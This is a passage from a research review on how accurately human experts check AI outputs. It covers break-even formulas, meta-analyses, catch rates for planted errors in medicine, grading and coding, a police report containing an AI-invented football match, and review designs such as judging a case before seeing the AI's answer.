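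Review worsens the result when the model is more accurate than the expert. When the model is less accurate, the expert corrects some of its errors, but patients would be better off if the expert had never seen its answer. Schlicker and colleagues found both problems in one experiment on heart sounds, where physicians scored below a reliable AI and, once it deteriorated, below their own unaided performance.

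The right test of expert review depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If it could let the model act alone, review is justified on accuracy only when the expert and model together are more accurate than the model alone. If the law requires an expert to decide, or nobody would accept the model's answer without one, the realistic alternative is an expert working without AI, and the comparison with that expert matters more. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its tool makes doctors more accurate even when doctors using the tool are less accurate than the tool alone.

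Two medical trials show that pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those using conventional resources. The difference was well within the margin of error. Yet the model, GPT-4, scored 92% on its own, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, both clearly better than the 75% they scored using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial did not find a significant difference between that score and the pairs' scores, so it gives no evidence that the clinicians improved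 on the AI's result and only a weak hint that they made it worse.

### What the combined experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the best-known synthesis of experiments on people working with AI in 2024. It covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between two ways of doing a task. They expressed these differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that results from tasks with different scales can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

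The average combines opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the human-AI combination did better than either alone when the human was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). This fits the break-even formula, since stronger experts are better able to recognise a wrong answer and leave a right one alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one decision task from the synthesis in which the AI was right 73% of the time, the pair 69% and the human alone 55%.

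*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later, self-updating synthesis by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but, even with newer models, worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35).

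Most of these experiments didn't measure the AI working alone, so they can't show whether people improved on it. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that did, so there is far less evidence for the first test than for the second. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the estimated loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. That would favour dividing the work over having an expert recheck everything, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons do not establish cause, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Results varied widely, and the measures included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Many of the studies therefore concern people working with AI in general and offer little evidence on how well a qualified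 reviewer checks a finished output.

AI agents also did nearly all the work of this synthesis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of three stages. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked samples of its own. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but agreed with only 83% of the full-text decisions about which papers to include. It attributed the disagreements to papers it could not open. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

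### Better models, the same final quality

If a reviewer's ability stays fixed while models improve, review should at some point stop helping. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025), a preregistered experiment, comes close to testing this directly. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. Merali randomly assigned them to work unaided or with one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages. Experienced professionals then graded the work from 0 to 7.

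Merali compared quality only on tasks that required analysis and writing but no outside tools, and also had the models do these tasks alone. Working alone, the models earned grades that rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. People working unaided averaged 3.52, while people with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had.

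People improved the work of the weaker models, raising its score from between 3.3 and 3.7 to about 4.3. With the strongest models, they submitted work well below what the model produced alone. Across all tasks, completion time fell by about 8% for each year of progress in the models, but the final product did not reflect the better models' higher quality.

Merali interprets this to mean that people limit what the model can deliver by settling for a fixed standard. The pay scheme could also explain it. Participants earned $15 for a task and another $15 if the grade was 5 or more, so they had good reason to move on once the work seemed good enough, since turning a 5 into a 7 earned them nothing. This probably explains part of the result, but it doesn't easily explain all of it. The average grade stayed below 5, and participants with the strongest models could often have earned the bonus by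 submitting the model's answer unchanged. They may not have known how good that answer was.

The participants also used a basic text-only chat interface with limited tools. They had to describe the task and move text back and forth, and may have received worse answers than the models gave when working alone. They were not strictly reviewers, because they did the task with help rather than receiving a finished draft to approve. Giving them the model's complete answer might have preserved more of its quality.

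### What a less accurate reviewer can still add

In medicine, the gap in accuracy between model and reviewer may already be wide. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

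*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The physician or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only the information requested. If the physician or AI orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model invents a plausible result. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

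The physicians were generalists, and in practice many of the hard cases would go to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. The study also compared physicians with the system rather than asking them to review its answers, so it does not measure c or f. Its results do allow a rough estimate of how accurate reviewers would need to be. Suppose physicians could fix 36% of the system's errors on the hard cases, the same as the share of those cases they diagnosed correctly on their own. Review would then help only if they changed fewer than 7.4% of the system's correct diagnoses to wrong ones. On the emergency cases, with 47% of errors fixed, the limit would be about 11.8%. The true value of c could be lower, because cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too. It could also be higher, because checking a proposed diagnosis can be easier than finding one.

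A person who is less accurate than the model can still improve the result if their errors differ from the model's. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analysed more than 2,000 written cases and found that mixed groups of physicians and language models outperformed individual physicians, single models, and physician-only or model-only groups. In that study, however, a system combined everyone's diagnoses, which is different from giving one physician the power to overrule the model.

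The reviewer may also have information that the model was not given. In Microsoft's simulation, the gatekeeper answers every proper question accurately, so a physician gains nothing from being in the room. Real patients forget things, and records contain mistakes. A physician may notice that someone looks much sicker than the notes suggest, or know that the patient refuses blood transfusions. This knowledge is valuable even if the physician would be less accurate than the model when given the same information.

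Such a reviewer could limit their overrides to cases where they can name a relevant fact that the model lacked. Suppose the model is wrong 17% of the time and a fifth of its errors come from missing context. A reviewer who fixed all of those, left the other errors alone and spoiled only 1% of the correct outputs would lower the error rate to 14.4%. The reviewer could also give the model the missing fact and ask it to try again, which would use the reviewer's knowledge without relying on their diagnosis.

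## How often experts catch the AI's errors

Researchers usually measure how many errors reviewers catch by showing qualified people output that is known to be wrong and counting how often they miss the error. In every test described here that yields a rate, reviewers missed more than half of the errors.

### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

The usual benchmark is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on BI-RADS, a standard scale, while the screen showed a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately supplied a wrong rating for 12 of the 40 test mammograms.

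| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures also give a rough false override rate. The very experienced radiologists departed from a correct suggestion 17.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 45.5% of the time. By the break-even formula, they would improve on the suggestions only if more than 28% were wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists, the break-even point is about 51%. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories, though, so some of these overrides may be ordinary differences of opinion.

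The experiment compared mammograms that had correct AI suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. It does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the second group without suggestions, and some of those mammograms may have been harder to rate. Sánchez, who appraised the experiment in his review, warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, and he thinks it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. He also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, so errors of omission are a problem too.

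In this experiment, experience helped but did not solve the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), likewise reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than others do. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a language model's wrong advice.

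### Wrong suggestions during a consultation

An expert may give the same wrong answer as the AI because the expert copied it or because both found the case difficult. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) designed their study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, to distinguish between these causes, at least on average.

Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's health service each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the physician could not see. The researchers did not need to plant errors, because the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where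 physicians could see it and in 47 of the 120 where they could not.

Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden, so the 57% can't all be attributed to reliance on the assistant. After adjustment for physician and case, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −3 to 37. Seeing the suggestion may well have misled some physicians, but the study is too small to establish this.

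Physicians who avoided the assistant's mistake could still make a different one. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often they got the diagnosis right. Physicians who saw suggestions put the correct diagnosis first in 79 consultations, and in 73 consultations their first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion. If all 73 of those were correct, they were right in only 6 of the 51 consultations with a wrong suggestion, or 12%. The same subtraction for physicians who didn't see the suggestions gives 14 of 47, or 30%. These numbers are small and unadjusted, but they show that the catch rate depends heavily on whether a catch means departing from the wrong suggestion, which physicians did 43% of the time, or also reaching the right diagnosis, which they did far less often.

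The physicians could not consult reference works or colleagues in either condition. In practice, such help might have let them catch some of the errors. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Teachers and an obviously wrong grade

A missed diagnosis may come from a lack of knowledge rather than deference to the AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the right answer easy to work out to help separate these two causes.

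Researchers recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece and showed each one a student's exercise with five answers and a list of which answers were right. The exercise came with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always incorrect. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers also randomised whether the proposed grade was labelled as coming from a human colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

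| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Proposed grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would miss the fair grade by 3 points. So on average, teachers corrected only part of the error whichever label they saw, even though the answers were already marked for them.

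In the harsh version, the AI label increased the distance. The two averages differed by 0.20 points, and by 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and county. The adjusted difference is 22% of the average distance under the human label. For lenient grades, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels, but that estimate was much less precise, and an effect as large as the one for harsh grades remains possible. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

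These distances don't measure how often teachers caught the errors. An average of 1.58 points could mean that about half of the teachers gave an 8 and the rest left the 5 alone, or that nearly all of them raised the grade about halfway to 8.

The teachers deferred to the algorithm even though they rated its ability below the human grader's in both versions and generally saw it less favourably. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness can look like competence, and in their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the lower ability ratings. The teachers also gave those ratings after grading the exercise, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. A reviewer who expresses doubts about AI in a survey may still leave its mistakes in place.

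The effect for harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain, and they are no evidence that confidence with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can recognise that an AI output is wrong and still not change it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) separately measured whether reviewers recognised errors and whether they acted on them.

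EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten of these criteria without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the scores with the AI's reasons, stated how far they agreed with each one and could revise their own ratings. Dong and colleagues warned them in the instructions that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them, but did not mention having altered 34 of the 120 AI scores, each by at least two points. The researchers later excluded 8 of these because the error was not clear enough to judge from the video, leaving 26 for the analysis.

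If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as flagging an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. The first break-even example uses these two rates. A less strict cut-off would have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

The experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of scores wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. They also caught 51% of scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too critical. The lower rate for overly critical scores resembles the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI grades, although 26 errors are too few to establish a pattern.

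The experts changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases where they had seen a planted error and in 17% of the cases where the AI's score was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings.

The experts had already recorded their own ratings, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI score had good reason to leave their rating unchanged. Leaving it unchanged does not mean that they let the error through, but in dependent review the same inaction would leave the error in place. The study shows that experts can notice an error without revising their rating, but it cannot show what share of errors would have survived in an ordinary workflow.

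The reference standard also has a weakness, because one researcher set the correct scores after seeing both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. But when Dong and colleagues replaced these scores with several kinds of expert consensus, the experts' measured ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones hardly changed.

### Programmers who were sure the code worked

Software allows a clearer test of correction, because a program either meets its requirements or does not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. All knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate programmers.

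Each person completed six short tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it made an error that failed an automated check, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a requirement. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples, question the agent and edit the program.

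The reviewers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was not a reliable sign that they had fixed the defect.

Few of the failures came from doing nothing at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt progressed.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
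|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways. The most common failure was to check the agent's work without making a check relevant to the defect. In one task, for example, the program had to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 23 attempts, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five others, they saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

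Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They probably spent some of the extra time making the repair, so the difference does not show that slower checking would have found more defects.

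After participants finished the first three tasks and saw how their programs had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better checks and read the results more accurately, but did not check more often. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. People who know they are being tested may be more alert than they would be at work, so 51% may be too high an estimate for everyday review.

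An obvious failure may briefly have a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

### A football match that never took place

Participants in these experiments knew that the output came from an AI system or an apparent human colleague, and that their job was to assess it. At work, people may not know one or both of these things. A police report in England shows what can happen when people approve a document without knowing where its claims came from.

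In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a Birmingham safety group on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group, which advises on safety at public events, decided that Maccabi's fans should receive no tickets. The police then wrote a report for another meeting on 24 October. In it, they stated that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place.

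The chief inspector of constabulary examined the case in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). One interviewee said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The most senior level of the force appears to have approved the force's report. But some of the report's material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated all the material it relied on.

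The chief constable told a committee of MPs on 6 January 2026 that the force did not use AI. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he later wrote to the committee's chair, saying he had only recently learned that the non-existent match came from Copilot. If the people who approved the report did not know it contained AI output, they had no particular reason to look for the kind of error that AI systems make.

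The match appeared in a document written after the safety group's first decision on 16 October, so the AI error cannot by itself explain the ban. The police did not mention the match when they briefed the group that day. Cooke nevertheless thought the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. The group's chair had also said the group would use the report as the basis for reconsidering the issue.

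The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated the inaccurate information in meetings and to the committee, which concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

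*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper on policing, argues that this kind of review is often incoherent. It argues that to find an error in a fluent AI-written analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, which means repeating the work the AI was supposed to save. This argument is too strong for the West Ham match, because a list of past fixtures would have shown that the match never took place. Invented facts of this kind, like the invented cases some lawyers have cited in court, are usually quick to check one at a time. The argument fits the claims about Amsterdam better. To assess those, Cooke's inspectors interviewed Dutch police commanders and compared the report with official Dutch accounts.

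The case shows that a senior person's signature on a report is weak evidence that anyone checked its facts. It doesn't provide a catch rate, because nobody has counted the AI errors that the force's staff removed from other reports.

### Why experts with AI can still do better

Experts who catch few of the AI's errors may still do better with it than without it. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with AI support, and Sánchez describes similar gains in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither colonoscopy trial measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of cancer.

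Two of the studies that exposed reviewers to wrong output also found benefits. In the Madrid simulation, physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The assistant was right more often than it was wrong, and physicians' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations when they could see it, compared with 47 of 73 when it was hidden.

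The gain was concentrated in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did about 8 percentage points worse with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this pattern as a question for further research, because they defined difficulty by how the unassisted physicians had performed.

In the EduPanel study, the experts' average error against the reference scores also fell after they saw the AI's unaltered ratings, from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. Part of the improvement may have come from rating the same videos a second time, and the improvement was smaller when the reference scores did not draw on the AI's comments. But at least some of the AI's contribution was real. In a video on cell division, it flagged that the narrator had placed DNA replication at the wrong stage, a mistake all 12 experts had accepted when they rated the video without the AI.

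Reviewers who miss most of the AI's errors can still be accurate overall if those errors are rare. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the weighted average of the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions was 61.7%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and both accuracy rates had stayed the same, they would have chosen the right category 76.7% of the time. Whether 76.7% is an improvement depends on how well they would have done without the AI.

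Liu and colleagues describe a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. They report that correct AI support increased the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten. That figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or below.

### The catch rates side by side

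The table leaves out the Greek teachers because Goulas and colleagues measured the size of the remaining error rather than how many teachers noticed it.

| Study and reviewers | Wrong outputs in the test | What counted as a catch | Caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | Choosing the right category | 20% (inexperienced), 46% (very experienced) | 20% (inexperienced), 18% (very experienced) |
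| Cusacovich and colleagues: 13 family physicians | 51 of 140 displayed suggestions | First diagnosis differed from the wrong suggestion | 43% | 18% |
| Dong and colleagues: 12 people with teaching experience | 34 of 120 scores, 26 of them analysed | Disagreeing with the AI's score | 44% | 10% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: 36 programmers | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks, visible ones in 2 more | Fixing the silent defect | 39% | Not reported |

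Three of the four studies report a figure close to 40%, but the similarity is partly a coincidence because they counted different things as catching an error. Programmers had to repair the error, while people rating videos only had to disagree with it and physicians only had to give a different first diagnosis, which could also be wrong. When the assistant's wrong suggestions were hidden, the physicians' first diagnoses differed from those suggestions 60% of the time, so the physicians' figure of 43% does not measure deliberate checking. If only correct first diagnoses counted, that figure would be about 12%.

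The errors were also far more common than they would be with a good model in routine use, where reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of errors. On the other hand, most participants had less at stake than they would at work, and some lacked their usual sources of help.

An average catch rate would depend most on which errors the researchers chose. In the coding study, the same group of participants, using the same agent and tools, fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

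## How the design of the review changes what reviewers catch

An organisation can decide when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, how much work it takes to disagree, what explanation comes with the answer and what warnings appear on the screen. It usually has no such control over which errors the AI makes. Researchers have tested all four design choices, though often on small groups or non-experts.

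### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to stay close to the first answer a person saw. A radiologist who reads "no pneumothorax" in a draft may look for signs that agree with it and stop once the image seems to fit. Cognitive forcing works against this by requiring the reviewer to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing functions to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine thinking. Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any step that makes people stop and think. The paper also notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

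A reviewer who commits to an answer early may also defend it when the AI is right, so cognitive forcing should help most when the AI is wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues tested it with an AI system that gradually failed. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be correct 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

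Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The forced group did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the rates at which reviewers caught errors. The researchers had predicted the opposite result. A simple calculation from the published averages and spreads gives an uncertainty range of about −2 to 27 points for the 12.5-point gap, so the experiment is stronger evidence that forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

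The forced group had not become worse at judging heart sounds, since the answers they gave before seeing the recommendation showed no significant decline across the blocks. In the last block, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they had changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, which fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. After the experiment, 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline.

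The task was a single step in a laboratory, with no patient to examine or vital signs to consult. The AI failed quickly and completely, whereas Schlicker and colleagues expect real failures to be more varied and often subtler, and time pressure to make them harder to catch. The blocks always came in the same order, so they cannot rule out order effects. They also cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched displays. Experience made no difference to the results, but more than a third of the participants had not yet qualified.

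### When the AI is usually right

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also varied the order, but their AI was mostly right and they planted no errors. The physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw GPT-4's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary reference works, then gave the model both the case and their answers.

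The AI-first group's lead, 85% to 82%, could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (range −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect only differences of 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (range 1.1 to 16).

The 75% score for physicians without AI comes from the first answers of the group that judged each case before seeing the AI's analysis, not from a separate control group. Comparing it with their later score therefore measures how much the same physicians improved after seeing the analysis, although a second look at the case may explain some of the gain. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 90% given in the abstract for the AI alone matches the median, but the average was 87%.

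Letting the physician go first also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it received the case and the answers together. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is less useful as a check on them. Designers can avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

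### What could reconcile the results

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) describes a third experiment, which tested both right and wrong advice. Yan recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and assigned 160 of them to work with AI recommendations. They read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and advised calling on pupils at random.

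Six of the 12 recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had 91% higher odds of choosing both the plan and the reason that an expert panel had selected. When the advice was right, their odds were 18% lower, with a range from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may not have reduced them.

These figures can be used to estimate when forcing is worthwhile. Suppose trainees who saw the advice first were right 40% of the time when it was misleading and 80% when it was correct. Based on Yan's odds ratios, trainees who judged first would be right 56% of the time when the advice was misleading and 77% when it was correct. Judging first would improve overall accuracy if more than about 17% of the advice was misleading. Counting only the uncertainty in the odds ratio for correct advice, that threshold could be anywhere from zero to about 37%.

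This helps explain the result from Everett and colleagues. Their AI was usually right, so physicians had less to gain from protection against its errors and more to lose by keeping their own answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite supporting earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

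It does not explain why forcing failed with the heart sounds, where the advice was often wrong. The participants may have committed to too little. Yan's trainees had to choose a reason and could compare the AI's advice with written evidence. Someone who has only marked a faint sound as abnormal has little evidence to weigh against the advice of a system with a reported accuracy of 96%. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two also differed in the participants' training and the kind of task.

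Forcing designs have failed elsewhere too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital that adopts an independent reading should therefore measure how often its reviewers abandon a correct first answer, which the software can record.

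### Making it easier or harder to disagree

Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because rejecting it creates work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,784 non-expert US crowd workers, people paid to do short online tasks. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors and scored only the last seven checks, in which four of the figures were wrong.

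Some workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison, at 68% against 66%, and no different after adjustment for the workers' characteristics.

In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the threshold for flagging an error without making people worse at telling errors from correct output. The higher threshold is still a problem if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary query. Reviewers who must justify every override in writing have a similar incentive to let errors pass, although Beck and colleagues did not test professionals. They recommend having one group flag errors and another correct them, which would remove the incentive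 but require more staff.

The experiment also tested pay and first impressions. Half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

The researchers also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this did not change how people handled the other seven. A worker who missed the early errors would have had no reason to grow suspicious, so the result does not show that people ignore mistakes they have noticed.

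The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. But Beck and colleagues did not assign people their attitudes, so the result doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. The Greek teachers who rated an algorithm's ability below a colleague's still deferred to its harsh grades.

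The type of error made a much larger difference than any of the design changes. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to recognize. Expert knowledge should help most with this last kind of error, and changes to the screen or the pay are unlikely to substitute for it.

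### Explaining the AI's answer

An explanation can help a reviewer if it exposes a step that is easy to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, where explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. By this reasoning, a link to the exact line in a contract should help more than a fluent paragraph about why the clause is valid.

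Spitzer and colleagues tested different kinds of AI explanation on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

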